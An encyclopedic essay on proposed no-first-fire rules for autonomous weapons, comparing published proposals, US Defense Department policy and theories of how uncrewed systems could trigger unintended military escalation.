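# No-First-Fire Rules for Autonomous Weapons and the Risk of Unintended Escalation

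## What a no-first-fire rule would govern

A proposed no-first-fire rule would forbid autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves, from firing the first shot of a fight unless a human had explicitly authorised that shot. The rule is meant to reduce the risk that a weapon on patrol, or one guarding a ship or a coast, starts a war that no government chose or widens one already under way. Researchers have outlined several versions, which differ considerably in their details.

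In a hypothetical encounter, an armed, uncrewed patrol boat is circling a reef that two states claim. Its operator watches by radio link from shore, a few hundred kilometres away. A crewed frigate from the rival state turns towards the boat and closes at speed. The captain may mean to ram the boat, photograph it or just assert his state's claim to the reef. Then the link drops. The boat still has its gun, its radar and software that can match the frigate to a stored profile of an enemy warship, but nobody ashore can see what is happening or send an order.

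Who decides whether the gun fires depends on how the owner built and configured the boat. If the gun needs an operator's command for each shot, it cannot fire now that the link is lost. If, before the boat left harbour, a commander set the gun to engage by itself, the decision lay with that commander and with the engineers who wrote the target profile, none of whom knew anything about this frigate. Under a no-first-fire rule, the boat would have to hold its fire as the frigate approached, and the gun could return fire by itself only after the frigate had fired at the boat.

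Crewed vessels can lose contact with command too. Nathan Leys opens *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020) with the Soviet submarine B-59, which had been out of contact with Soviet command for two days on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. American warships dropped practice depth charges to make it surface, and the crew took this for an attack. The submarine carried nuclear torpedoes, and its officers had authority to use them without asking Moscow. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to consent because he did not believe the Americans were attacking, and under Soviet procedure his refusal was enough to stop the launch. Leys asks what would have happened if a computer chip had made the decision. The question is fair, but the human safeguard was not entirely reassuring either, because it depended on one officer's judgement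 in a hull heated to 45 degrees Celsius.

### Autonomous, uncrewed, supervised

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a human has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article on the law of armed conflict, calls this the predominant view. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first published in October 2025, explains how such weapons work. Sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or a radar signature. The system compares the readings with a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target, and uses force if they match. The person who activates the weapon therefore cannot know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. This process does not require artificial intelligence,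 and the ICRC counts even mines as autonomous weapons. Autonomous steering alone does not qualify, so a boat that navigates by itself but waits for a human to fire is not an autonomous weapon.

"Uncrewed system" is a wider term for any vehicle with nobody aboard, whether a person pilots it remotely or it runs by itself. Leys finds little physical difference between the Israeli Harpy, a drone that searches for radars and dives into them without further orders, and the remotely piloted American Predator. Thomas Shugart explains in *Autonomy and International Stability*, a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), that autonomy is mostly a matter of software. The captain of the invented frigate therefore cannot tell by looking whether a person or a program controls the vehicle he is facing.

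Many weapons also have a supervised mode, in which the machine engages targets by itself while a human watches and can stop it. The ICRC reports that a human operator supervises almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time. Supervising a distant machine requires a working link and enough time to notice a mistake and act. If the radio link to a patrol boat fails, nobody is supervising its gun, which can keep firing unless its designers made it stop when the link is lost.

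These definitions are disputed at the edges. Frank Sauer, in the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (2016), classes the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against missiles, as "automatic" rather than autonomous because it repeats preprogrammed actions within tight limits. The ICRC counts such close-in guns as autonomous weapons, or at least as weapons with autonomous modes. It also counts mines as autonomous weapons, but the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons excludes them. A state could therefore sign up to a no-first-fire rule and exempt its coastal gun by calling it automatic.

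### Which escalation the rule addresses

Unintended escalation comes in two forms. Accidental escalation starts with an accident or unplanned incident. For example, a software fault makes the patrol boat fire on the frigate, and the frigate's fleet shoots back. Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act whose effect on the other side nobody foresaw. The depth charges dropped around B-59 nearly caused this kind of escalation. The Americans meant them as a signal to surface and did not know that the submarine had nuclear torpedoes.

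A no-first-fire rule would not prevent deliberate escalation. A government that wants its fleet to fire first because it expects to win that way would authorise the shot, which the rule allows. Shugart thinks the temptation is real in naval war, where a surprise salvo of missiles can turn the smaller navy into the larger one within minutes. Shugart concedes that confidence-building measures, the group of notifications, hotlines and conduct rules to which a no-first-fire rule would belong, help states that want to avoid a war but do not restrain one that has decided to escalate.

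Even against unintended escalation, a no-first-fire rule would give only partial protection. A rule written in code offers little protection when the code is faulty. It would do more in a case that Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre describe in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), where the software works exactly as its programmers intended but does something the commander would not have wanted a human to do in the same situation. That case doesn't fit neatly into either accidental or inadvertent escalation, and it may well be the one where the rule is most useful.

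The rule is also limited to firing. Horowitz and Scharre point out that non-lethal acts, such as crossing into another state's territory, can raise tensions. A boat that never fires can still stray into another state's waters.

If an autonomous system fires on a country's forces, Horowitz and Scharre note, the victim may not know whether the shot was a signal from the other side's leaders or an accident. A no-first-fire rule would narrow the possibilities without settling the question. A first shot from a boat under the rule would be either a malfunction or a human order, and those call for very different replies.

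### Where the machines wait

The rule matters most in what Leys calls a crisis, a period of heightened tension and increased military activity before either side has launched an armed attack. During a crisis, autonomous weapons wait near a rival's forces in three settings, and the rule would work differently in each.

The patrol boat belongs to the first setting, mobile patrols in contested areas. When Horowitz and Scharre wrote in January 2021, drones had already been involved in several escalatory incidents in the East China Sea, the South China Sea, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz. They paraphrase the kind of order that patrols receive as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". A human officer can work out what this means in a given situation, but they wrote that the AI systems of the time had no ability to understand such broad guidance. That point is now weaker, because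 current systems cope far better with loosely worded instructions. Their other point has held up better. Commanders cannot foresee every situation that a patrol will meet, so whatever they program in advance limits their choices later. Militaries also want autonomy partly so that vehicles can keep operating without a reliable link, which means a vehicle may be unable to receive new orders when it most needs them.

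Some patrolling weapons search for targets. The Harpy can loiter over an area for several hours looking for enemy radars, according to *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, a 2019 Arms Control Association article by Michael Klare. Switching on a radar is not firing a weapon, so a Harpy that dived on one in a crisis would be firing first. The rule would forbid the attack unless a human had explicitly authorised it.

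The second setting is the defence of a fixed site or a ship, where machines react to threats that arrive too fast for a human decision. Sauer's examples are the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets. A no-first-fire rule would not forbid shooting down an incoming missile, because somebody has already fired it. But the Phalanx can also detect, track and fire at enemy aircraft automatically, as IEEE Spectrum's *Ban or No Ban, Hard Questions Remain on Autonomous Weapons* notes. An approaching aircraft may be an attacker, a scout or an airliner off course, and it has not necessarily fired at anything. The rule may therefore restrict the Phalanx's use against aircraft but not against missiles.

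American policy on such defences has loosened somewhat. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, annotates the January 2023 text of the Defense Department's directive, which requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend crewed ships or staffed installations are exempt from this extra review if they target equipment, not people, and are used for local defence against attacks that are time-critical or come in overwhelming numbers. The 2023 text added a similar exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, but Scharre notes that it omits the condition about the type of attack. If the invented patrol boat were American, its supervised gun would fall under this new exemption. The boat's users would still have to follow the law of war and their rules of engagement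 (a military's orders on when and how its forces may use force), because the exemption only removes the extra review.

Border sentries are the third setting, and the one where the likely target is a person. South Korea's SGR-A1, a stationary armed robot for the demilitarized zone with North Korea, uses thermal and optical sensors to identify, track and verbally challenge intruders. TRENDS Research & Advisory, a think tank, says it can fire without human input but that current deployments reportedly require human authorisation first. If the reports are right, the sentry already operates under a stricter rule than no-first-fire, because a human approves every shot, not only the first. That restriction comes from how the army uses the robot rather than from its hardware.

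### Neighbouring ideas

A no-first-fire rule is easily confused with nuclear no-first-use, a state's pledge not to use nuclear weapons unless an enemy has used them first. *Beyond Deadlock* (Zając 2022) applies that pledge to autonomous weapons, so that states would build them but promise not to use them first. Zając is concerned with indiscriminate killing, and he offers the pledge as a fallback in case the machines come to dominate some kinds of combat while remaining unable to comply with the laws of war. A human order to send autonomous weapons into battle first would break his pledge, whereas a no-first-fire rule permits the first shot only if a human orders it. If the frigate opened fire with an ordinary gun and a human crew, the no-first-fire rule would let the patrol boat shoot back by itself, but a strict reading of Zając's pledge would not, because the enemy had not yet used an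 autonomous weapon.

A ban goes further than either, at least for the weapons it covers. Human Rights Watch has proposed a treaty that would impose a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force and prohibit the development, production and use of certain weapons. The ICRC wants a narrower ban, on autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour their users cannot sufficiently understand or predict. It would restrict all other autonomous weapons according to the type of target, the duration and area of operation, the presence of civilians and the quality of supervision. The ICRC lists conflict escalation among the dangers of autonomous weapons, but none of its proposed limits depends on who fired first. A patrol boat that could attack only warships, in an empty stretch of sea and under proper supervision, might start a war by firing first even though it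 met all of these limits.

Some proposals would ban only "offensive" autonomous weapons. A guest article in IEEE Spectrum objects that offensive and defensive weapons can't be cleanly separated, citing the Phalanx as an example. A no-first-fire rule avoids that problem because it depends on the order of the shots, not the type of weapon. However, someone or something must establish who shot first, and it is legally contested whether a threatening approach should count as an attack before any shot is fired.

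Finally, a no-first-fire rule differs from a requirement that a human control every shot. Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), treats the duty to keep meaningful human control as a different approach from prohibiting a class of weapons, even if the two seem closely related. If that duty means a human decision for each engagement, the patrol boat could not even return fire while its link was down. A no-first-fire rule requires a human decision only for the move from peace to fighting, and leaves what follows to other rules. The US directive is looser still, calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and permitting supervised weapons to engage by themselves.

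"No-first-fire rule" has no fixed meaning in the literature. Horowitz and Scharre describe a "shoot-second posture", in which autonomous systems do not fire unless an opponent has fired at them first. Leys, working from the law of self-defence, discusses "first-blow absorption", or accepting the opponent's first strike before replying. Both ideas overlap with a no-first-fire rule but do not match it exactly. "No first use" is also ambiguous in articles about autonomous weapons, so readers may need to check which idea the author means.

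### The available evidence

No state is known to have tested such a rule in a crisis, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from written proposals, theories of how crises escalate, law and military doctrine, reports of real incidents with automated defences and uncrewed patrols, war games, survey experiments, and the record of older agreements on how rival forces behave when they meet. The proposals are tentative. Horowitz and Scharre present theirs as preliminary concepts for research and discussion, and say they are not specifically advocating any of them.

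Direct evidence is missing partly because the machines are new. Shugart notes that most militaries have relatively little experience with uncrewed systems. He also finds that few major wars have grown out of close encounters between ships and aircraft, so even a peaceful decade under a no-first-fire rule would be little evidence that the rule worked. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a state was following the rule. They can watch what a patrol boat does, as Horowitz and Scharre observe, but they cannot inspect its code, and a boat that holds its fire on routine patrols may be programmed to fire first in a crisis.

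Scholars have also paid more attention to how autonomous weapons would behave during a war than to whether they might start one. Leys found a large literature on whether these weapons can obey the law on conduct during a war, but only two papers that dealt meaningfully with the law on starting one. According to Leys, the position papers that the United States, Russia and China had submitted to the main UN talks on these weapons did not address the law on starting a war either, although China's warned that the weapons would make wars easier to begin. Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, likewise found that machines opening hostilities without human oversight had received less attention than their conduct once fighting has begun.

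## The rules that have been proposed and what they leave open

### The shoot-second posture

The closest published proposal to a no-first-fire rule is one paragraph in Horowitz and Scharre's CNAS report. They would prefer states to agree on common rules for how autonomous systems behave when they meet. If states don't agree, they suggest that a country could announce its own rule, such as "If you fire at our autonomous ship/aircraft/vehicle, it will fire back defensively."

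By itself the announcement is only a threat. It gives a rival captain a reason not to shoot at the patrol boat, but no assurance that the boat won't shoot first. The shoot-second posture provides that assurance by requiring the boat to wait for him to fire. Horowitz and Scharre claim that if every nation adopted both, the result could be "a mutually stable situation". No machine would fire first, and people would have less reason to do so because the machine would fire back. They compare the announcement to a driver declaring that he will keep to the right and advising everyone else to do the same.

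The comparison works only if both sides want to avoid the crash, as Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge. A driver gains nothing by swerving into oncoming traffic, but a navy may gain a great deal by firing first. Their own historical example is prize law, which had long governed how ships could treat each other in wartime. In the First World War, submarines could comply with it only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare. An autonomous boat that must take the first hit is in much the same position as a surfaced submarine, unless its owner can accept losing it.

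The rival captain also has to know that the announcement applies to the boat in front of him. Horowitz and Scharre consider marking autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts, but warn that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be more dangerous than no signal. Operators have sometimes misunderstood the automation in their own equipment, so an outsider trying to interpret a coloured light would probably do worse.

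The posture, as worded, has no provision for a human to authorise an exception. On a strict reading, an operator could not order the patrol boat to open fire. A no-first-fire rule is based on a looser reading, in which a shot that an operator orders counts as the operator's own.

Three years later, Scharre described automatic return fire as a danger. *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (Scharre 2024) recalls two incidents in which other states brought down remotely piloted American drones, and notes that a human decided how to respond each time. An autonomous drone programmed to fire back could escalate such an incident "without any deliberate human decision to do so". The two positions are compatible, because the 2021 claim concerns the chance that anyone fires first and the 2024 warning concerns what happens once somebody has. They are still in tension, since a more certain automatic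 reply better deters a deliberate shot but also makes a nervous gunner's mistake more likely to lead to an exchange of fire.

The broader idea drew some interest in China. Horowitz and Scharre cite a February 2020 article by Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's People's Liberation Army, who called for confidence-building measures between the United States and China, including on military AI. His model was the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. As they describe it, he called for talks on conduct in general and did not go as far as proposing a rule about firing.

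### Leys's rules for a crisis

Leys develops his proposals in more detail, under three headings: first-blow absorption, command and control, and an "orange box" rule. He addresses them to the militaries that program and deploy autonomous weapons. He says little about enforcement and hopes that states will adopt the rules out of self-interest.

First-blow absorption applies to swarms, groups of networked machines that can lose some members and keep working. The US military has tested a swarm of about a hundred small drones that a fighter jet releases in flight. Leys imagines a swarm of autonomous aircraft patrolling a disputed border when the radar of a surface-to-air missile locks on to them. Their software predicts that an incoming missile will destroy between 5 and 10 per cent of the swarm. Under his rule the aircraft may dodge, but they may not fire at the missile or its launcher until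 the missile has detonated. He would not expect a human pilot to wait like this, but he thinks a swarm loses little by waiting and gains better evidence, since actual losses are stronger proof of an attack than a program's prediction. The swarm can also match its response to the damage it has suffered.

Forbidding the aircraft to shoot at the missile itself seems stricter than his argument requires, because nobody is aboard a missile.

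Leys makes an exception when an attack threatens human life. If an artillery battery is preparing to fire on a populated area, the machines may fire first. This is a large exception because the software must predict what the gunners are about to do, and absorbing the first attack was supposed to make such predictions unnecessary. The rule also would not cover the lone patrol boat from the earlier example, because a single boat cannot lose a tenth of its force and continue operating.

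His command-and-control rules deal with machines that have lost contact. The first is a "jus ad bellum switch", a simple signal that indicates whether hostilities are under way (jus ad bellum is the Latin term for the law on starting wars). A state that had lost its satellites could still send this signal to its submarines by very low frequency radio, which carries little data but enough for this purpose. An autonomous submarine that comes across an enemy destroyer may torpedo it if the war is still on, but if the war has ended, it may fire only if the destroyer poses an immediate threat.

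For when no signal gets through, Leys proposes a timer. After perhaps 72 hours without confirmation that hostilities continue, the weapon would stop searching for targets and switch to a defensive setting. He accepts that an enemy might hack this mechanism, and that the weapon might hold its fire when shooting would be lawful and useful. He replies that a military unable to secure basic communications will probably lose anyway, and that the opposite mistake, attacking after hostilities have ended, could be illegal.

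Even the defensive setting is weaker than a no-first-fire rule. Leys bases it on the *Caroline* standard, a nineteenth-century test that permits force when the need is "instant, overwhelming" and leaves no time for deliberation. A submarine could therefore fire first, with no human involved, if its software classified the threat as immediate enough.

The orange box rule, named after aircraft flight recorders, would require a weapon to save all the data behind a decision to fire in anticipatory self-defence before it fires. Leys thinks this would lower the risk that hacking or spoofing (feeding false signals to sensors) leads to an unintended conflict. The data could help a government show that nobody ordered a shot, but a rival would have to trust a recording that the government could have edited.

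### What American policy requires

American policy has no equivalent rule. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets requirements for design, testing, training and approval, and none of its policy provisions depends on who fired first. In CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, explains that the directive, contrary to a common misreading, does not require a human "in the loop", who approves each step, or "on the loop", who watches and can intervene. Work was describing the 2012 text, but the 2023 version keeps its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment".

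The directive exempts supervised defences of crewed ships and staffed bases from senior review, and this exemption doesn't forbid a weapon to fire first either. Its phrase "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" implies that someone else has started the attack, but it only determines which weapons skip the review. The exemption also covers networked defence, where the weapon is not on the ship or base it protects. Breaking Defense reports that the deputy secretary can waive the review for other weapons in cases of "urgent military need". Any ban on firing first would therefore have to come from the rules of engagement.

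The policy may already be out of date. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One stated aim, quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary in a letter what safeguards would apply if the revision curtailed human judgement over the use of force. The 90 days ran out in early September, and no new text appears to be public.

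In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urged the Pentagon to use the update to tighten its terms, because people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous" with "operator-supervised" weapons. A no-first-fire rule would change little for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a human has selected, but it would have a real effect on operator-supervised weapons, which can select their own.

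Targeting doctrine may be moving the other way. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, describes an April 2026 revision whose new chapter on the future includes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If those actions include firing, this would be nearly the opposite of a no-first-fire rule, because a human could stop the first shot but would not have to order it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

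*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would require autonomous weapons to allow for human supervision, include a means of intervening, and record the data and logic used to select targets. These records would supply much of what Leys wants from his orange box. None of the provisions Liang lists concerns firing first, and it is uncertain whether the bill will become law.

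### Four versions, one encounter

Suppose the patrol boat's link is down, the rival frigate is close by, and a coastguard cutter from the boat's own state, with a crew of twelve, is a kilometre away. Under every version of the rule, an operator could have ordered a shot while the link worked. The versions differ in what the gun may do when nobody can give an order.

- **First shot only:** a human must approve the opening shot of the fight. Once either side has fired it, the gun may engage by itself.
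- **Every shot:** a human must approve each shot.
- **Self-defence:** the gun may by itself answer fire aimed at the boat, for as long as that fire lasts.
- **Defence of others:** the gun may also answer fire aimed at friendly vessels or people nearby.

| What has happened | First shot only | Every shot | Self-defence | Defence of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The frigate closes at speed and locks its targeting radar on the boat | Hold fire | Hold fire | Hold fire | Hold fire |
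| The frigate fires at the boat | May fire | Hold fire | May fire | May fire |
| The frigate fires at the cutter but not at the boat | Unclear | Hold fire | Hold fire | May fire |
| The frigate fired at the boat, then stopped and turned away | May fire | Hold fire | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| The boat fired one shot that its operator had approved, and the frigate has not replied | May fire | Hold fire | Hold fire | Hold fire |
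| The frigate attacked the boat, and a second frigate now arrives without firing | Unclear | Hold fire | Hold fire | Hold fire |

All four versions forbid the gun to fire in the first row, so each is a no-first-fire rule in the basic sense. The "first shot only" version is the loosest in most of the other rows. It stops applying once the fight has begun, so the gun could go on shooting at a frigate that was leaving unless another rule prevented it. Its two unclear entries come from the word "first", which could refer to the boat's first shot, the first in this encounter or the first between the two states. Under the last reading, one exchange of fire at the reef could lift the restriction on every autonomous gun in the fleet.

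Requiring human approval for every shot avoids these problems, but the frigate could then stop the boat from firing by jamming its link. The ICRC (2026) holds that humans must determine the lawfulness of the attacks they plan, decide upon or execute. That principle applies to a return shot as much as to an opening one, but it need not mean approving every round separately. Work argues that such a requirement would be impractical in war, citing the CBU-105, an American bomb that releases 40 submunitions, each of which finds and attacks an armoured vehicle within seconds. Supervising them individually would take 40 operators.

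The self-defence version is closest to the shoot-second posture. The boat's software only has to establish that someone has fired at the boat. Defence of others is much harder, because the software must identify from a distance who is attacking whom. If the cutter fired first, on the side the boat's cameras could not see, the boat would be joining a fight its own side had started. Leys would go further where lives are at stake. Under his exception, a swarm could fire before the frigate did if its software predicted an attack on the cutter.

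### What counts as fire

Horowitz and Scharre's sample wording leaves "fire" undefined. On a narrow definition, first fire is the first launch of a projectile, missile or explosive at a person, vehicle or installation. A broad definition would include any first act that damages or disables the target, by any means.

The definition determines both what a machine may not do first and when it may respond. Under the broad definition, the patrol boat could not start jamming the frigate's radar by itself, but it could answer jamming with gunfire. The narrow definition would allow the first and forbid the second. A cautious state would do better to use both, applying the broad definition to what its own machine may do first and the narrow one to when the machine may return fire.

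Radar lock is the easiest case because nobody has fired, although locking a targeting radar on to a boat may be the last step before a launch. Leys's swarm must hold its fire during the lock and even when a missile follows.

Jamming is a harder case because it may be what cut the boat's link. If jamming counted as fire, the frigate's jamming would both cut off the human operator and allow the boat's gun to fire. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive treats non-kinetic effects as a form of force, but it exempts autonomous weapons from senior review if they use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment and comply with a separate directive. Unlike the exemptions for defensive guns and missiles, this one does not require an operator to supervise the weapon. An American patrol boat could therefore carry a jammer that had not undergone senior review and that started jamming by itself,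 with no one supervising it.

A laser that dazzles the boat's camera for a few seconds resembles jamming, but one that burns out the camera damages the boat, as a bullet would. In either case, the software may register only the loss of the picture.

A rival can ram or seize an autonomous weapon without firing a shot. Scharre describes how a Russian fighter caused an American Reaper drone to crash in the Black Sea in March 2023 by interfering with it. A literal shoot-second rule would not have let an armed autonomous drone fire in response, because the fighter had not fired. A rival who understood the rule could also tow away an autonomous patrol boat. Firing on the boarding party would mean killing people to save a machine, so a sensible rule would probably forbid it. The owner would then need another safeguard, such as software that locks the gun and wipes the boat's memory.

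Warning shots pose the reverse problem, because the frigate has fired but not at the boat. The boat's software would have to distinguish a warning from a failed attack by where the shells landed, but both can land in the same place. Leys's requirement of actual losses handles this better than a requirement that the boat be "fired upon", since a warning shot destroys nothing. If the boat fired a warning shot, that would be the first shot of the encounter and would need a human's approval.

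His requirement also helps with sensor errors, since a hole in the hull is much harder to fake than a radar track. Without it, if a glitch or a spoofed signal made the software register a shot that nobody fired, the boat would fire first and its log would record a lawful reply.

### Shots at a machine

Under Horowitz and Scharre's declaration, an attack on a machine plainly counts as an attack, since the declaration is meant to deter people from shooting at the machine. But Leys argues that robots are worth less than human life, so a threat to machines alone may not justify as much force as a threat to people.

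The difference becomes clear if the frigate shells the patrol boat and the boat's gun returns fire, killing three sailors. The frigate fired first, but nobody was aboard the boat, so the boat caused the first deaths. The frigate's government would have to respond to those deaths regardless of who fired first. A rule could prevent this outcome by requiring human approval before a machine first fires on anything with people aboard, unless other people are in danger. That would be stricter than the shoot-second posture and would weaken the threat meant to protect the boat.

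Leys thinks the International Court of Justice's past rulings leave it unclear whether force used by a machine without a direct human order counts as an "armed attack" and so entitles the victim to defend itself.

### Approval given in advance

A no-first-fire rule requires explicit authorisation, but that authorisation could come seconds or days before the shot, and it could cover one named ship or anything that matches a target profile.

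Under Work's principles, only a human may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill someone. He counts switching on an autonomous weapon as such a decision, and the weapon may then complete the sequence without further oversight. But Work was writing about armed conflict, and he also requires a direct tie to "a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack". A commander who sends a boat to patrol a reef in peacetime has not made that decision. If switching the weapon on were enough, the commander who set the patrol boat's gun to automatic in harbour would have authorised every later shot, and the no-first-fire rule would have no effect.

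Scharre's 2024 article sets a much stricter standard. Before authorising an attack, a person should have specific and sufficient information about the target, weapon, environment and context to determine whether the attack is lawful. A commander who had never heard of the frigate could not meet this standard.

Many real cases would fall between the two. Suppose the operator identifies the frigate at nine in the morning and approves a shot if it comes within two kilometres. The link fails at ten. At noon the frigate comes within two kilometres, carrying survivors from a sinking fishing boat. The approval was explicit and named the target, but the operator would surely have withdrawn it. The American directive requires weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with what commanders and operators intended, and otherwise to stop or request new instructions. A boat with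 no link cannot request instructions, so outside those limits it would have to stop. But the directive's policy section sets no limit in hours, and a shot at two kilometres at noon may be within the operator's limits.

The Pentagon faced a version of this problem with the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System. According to Work, the weapon could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and destroy any that matched its target library. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders worried about unintended attacks, especially when the weapon searched larger areas or for longer. An approval to fire at a moving frigate also becomes unreliable as time passes, probably within minutes if other ships are nearby. Leys's 72-hour timer, which he designed for a war already under way, would be far too long for a crisis at the reef.

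A state that adopted the rule would therefore need to require each approval to specify a target, an area and an expiry time, and to decide how many shots one approval covers. Work notes that American policy treats weapons like the CBU-105 as attacking human-selected targets because a person chose the group of vehicles, even though each submunition picks its own target within that group.

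## Theory: how machines could start a fight, and what waiting costs

A no-first-fire rule with target lists, expiry times and limits on every approval is burdensome, so it is worth having only if autonomous weapons could plausibly start a fight without it and the side that adopts it can survive the other side's first shot. No known war began with an autonomous weapon, so theorists rely on similar cases, hypothetical crises and simple models.

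This section draws mostly on two articles. Altmann and Sauer (2017) argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that these weapons would contribute to an arms race and make crises more dangerous, and they call for a ban. Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018), written two years before he proposed his rules for swarms, works through five imagined crises involving the United States. He calls them illustrative rather than predictive, so they can show that a chain of events is coherent, but not how likely it is.

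### Orders that software cannot follow

In their CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre paraphrase a patrol order to defend territorial claims without starting a war. These two goals conflict whenever a rival challenges those claims. For a machine, engineers have to settle the conflict beforehand by turning the order into numbers, such as the distance at which an approaching vessel counts as a threat. If a situation they didn't foresee arises months later, the machine can follow those numbers without any malfunction and still do something the other side sees as an attack.

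Leys's second scenario follows this pattern. China declares an air defence identification zone over contested islands in the South China Sea and demands that foreign aircraft identify themselves there. The United States rejects the zone and flies patrols through it. In one patrol, four autonomous combat aircraft escort a piloted F-35 fighter. A Chinese drone harries the patrol and comes so close that one escort's software classifies it as an imminent danger to the F-35. The escort is too near the F-35 to shoot, so it rams the drone. Each government accuses the other of recklessness and sends more uncrewed patrols.

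Humans cause such collisions too. Leys based the scenario loosely on the Hainan Island incident of 2001, when a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane, both flown by people, collided. When the machines are autonomous, somebody has chosen their response long before the encounter, and nobody can reconsider it at the time.

Under the narrow definition of fire, a no-first-fire rule would not have prevented the collision, because the escort never launched anything. Under the broad definition, the rule would have forbidden the escort to ram without human approval. The F-35's pilot was close enough to give that approval, but may not have had time.

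Programmers can also fail to foresee what their own machine will do. Leys's example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which beat the world's top human player in 2017. DeepMind then released games it had played against itself, and Go experts found the strategies completely unfamiliar. A weapon that adapts its own tactics could likewise adopt a strategy of striking first that no commander chose. Leys concedes that soldiers also sometimes open fire when their commanders would have forbidden it, but he thinks a commander can predict how soldiers will interpret their rules of engagement better than he can predict how such a machine will act.

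A no-first-fire rule could hold however strange a machine's tactics became. AlphaGo's moves were strange but always legal, because the rules of Go limited what it could play. Designers could limit a weapon in a similar way by putting the block on the first shot outside the part of the software that adapts. The block would still depend on the sensors correctly reporting whether anyone had fired.

### Two machines reacting to each other

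In the earlier reef example, only one side had a machine. Altmann and Sauer worry more about cases where both sides do. They imagine rival swarms close together in a severe crisis, when both governments think war may break out. Waiting for a human to decide could mean losing the swarm, so each side lets its software respond to signs of attack within a split second. One swarm's software misclassifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame, and the swarm dodges or shoots. The other swarm's software classifies that as an attack and responds, and the two sides are exchanging fire before anyone ashore understands what is happening.

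Tests would be unlikely to reveal this problem, because rival militaries don't practice against each other's software. Leys points out that even lessons from an encounter between two systems may not apply once either side replaces its system.

Such loops have already happened in commerce. In April 2011, as Altmann and Sauer recount, two sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other and raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million before one of the sellers stepped in. The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 was more serious. High-speed trading programs played an essential part in a sudden collapse of American share prices, and automatic circuit breakers stopped the fall by suspending high-speed trading.

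The stock market analogy shows that programs can drive each other to a result nobody wanted, faster than people can follow. It is much weaker evidence about weapons. Altmann and Sauer themselves note that a stock exchange has an authority that can halt all trading, while states have no such authority above them, which makes the military case worse. Other differences make it better. Trading programs act constantly, and every trade moves a price that other programs track. A patrol boat rarely does anything that another machine has to respond to, and its gun has limited ammunition. Markets have also crashed often enough for people to study how frequently it happens, but nobody has comparable figures for armed machines.

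If each side built a no-first-fire rule into its own machines, close passes, radar locks and sudden turns could no longer lead to shooting by themselves, so most loops would stop there. The glint is harder to handle, because a machine that mistakes it for incoming fire will still shoot, and the other side's machine will then return fire, as the rule allows.

Even a low error rate could matter if many machines are on patrol. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rivals' machines meet 50 times a day and that each machine wrongly registers incoming fire once in 10,000 encounters. That gives 100 chances for an error every day, so an unintended shot would occur about once every 100 days. If the machines had to wait for actual damage before firing, as Leys later proposed for swarms, most of those errors would do no harm.

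### Signal or malfunction

Horowitz and Scharre worry that the victim of a machine's shot may not know whether it was a signal or an accident. If the victim's leaders mistake a deliberate attack for an accident, they may invite another, but if they mistake an accident for an attack, they may start the war themselves. In a crisis, with the public demanding a response, assuming the worst can seem safer.

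In the last of Leys's scenarios, set during tension in the South China Sea, an autonomous American aircraft classifies the radar of an autonomous Chinese air defence system as hostile and attacks it pre-emptively. The clash destroys both machines and the logs that might have shown why each acted as it did. Each government accuses the other of provoking the conflict, and a war follows. A no-first-fire rule would have forbidden the attack because no human had approved it.

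Better records would be of limited help. Leys mentions a proposal by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, for a "black box" that can explain a machine's decisions afterwards. He doubts that this would be much use if a malfunction had already led to fighting. Even the weapon's owner may not understand its decision. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, notes that the neural networks in such systems reveal very little about why they reach a decision. A leader might truthfully tell a rival that he doesn't know why his aircraft fired, but that may not reassure the rival.

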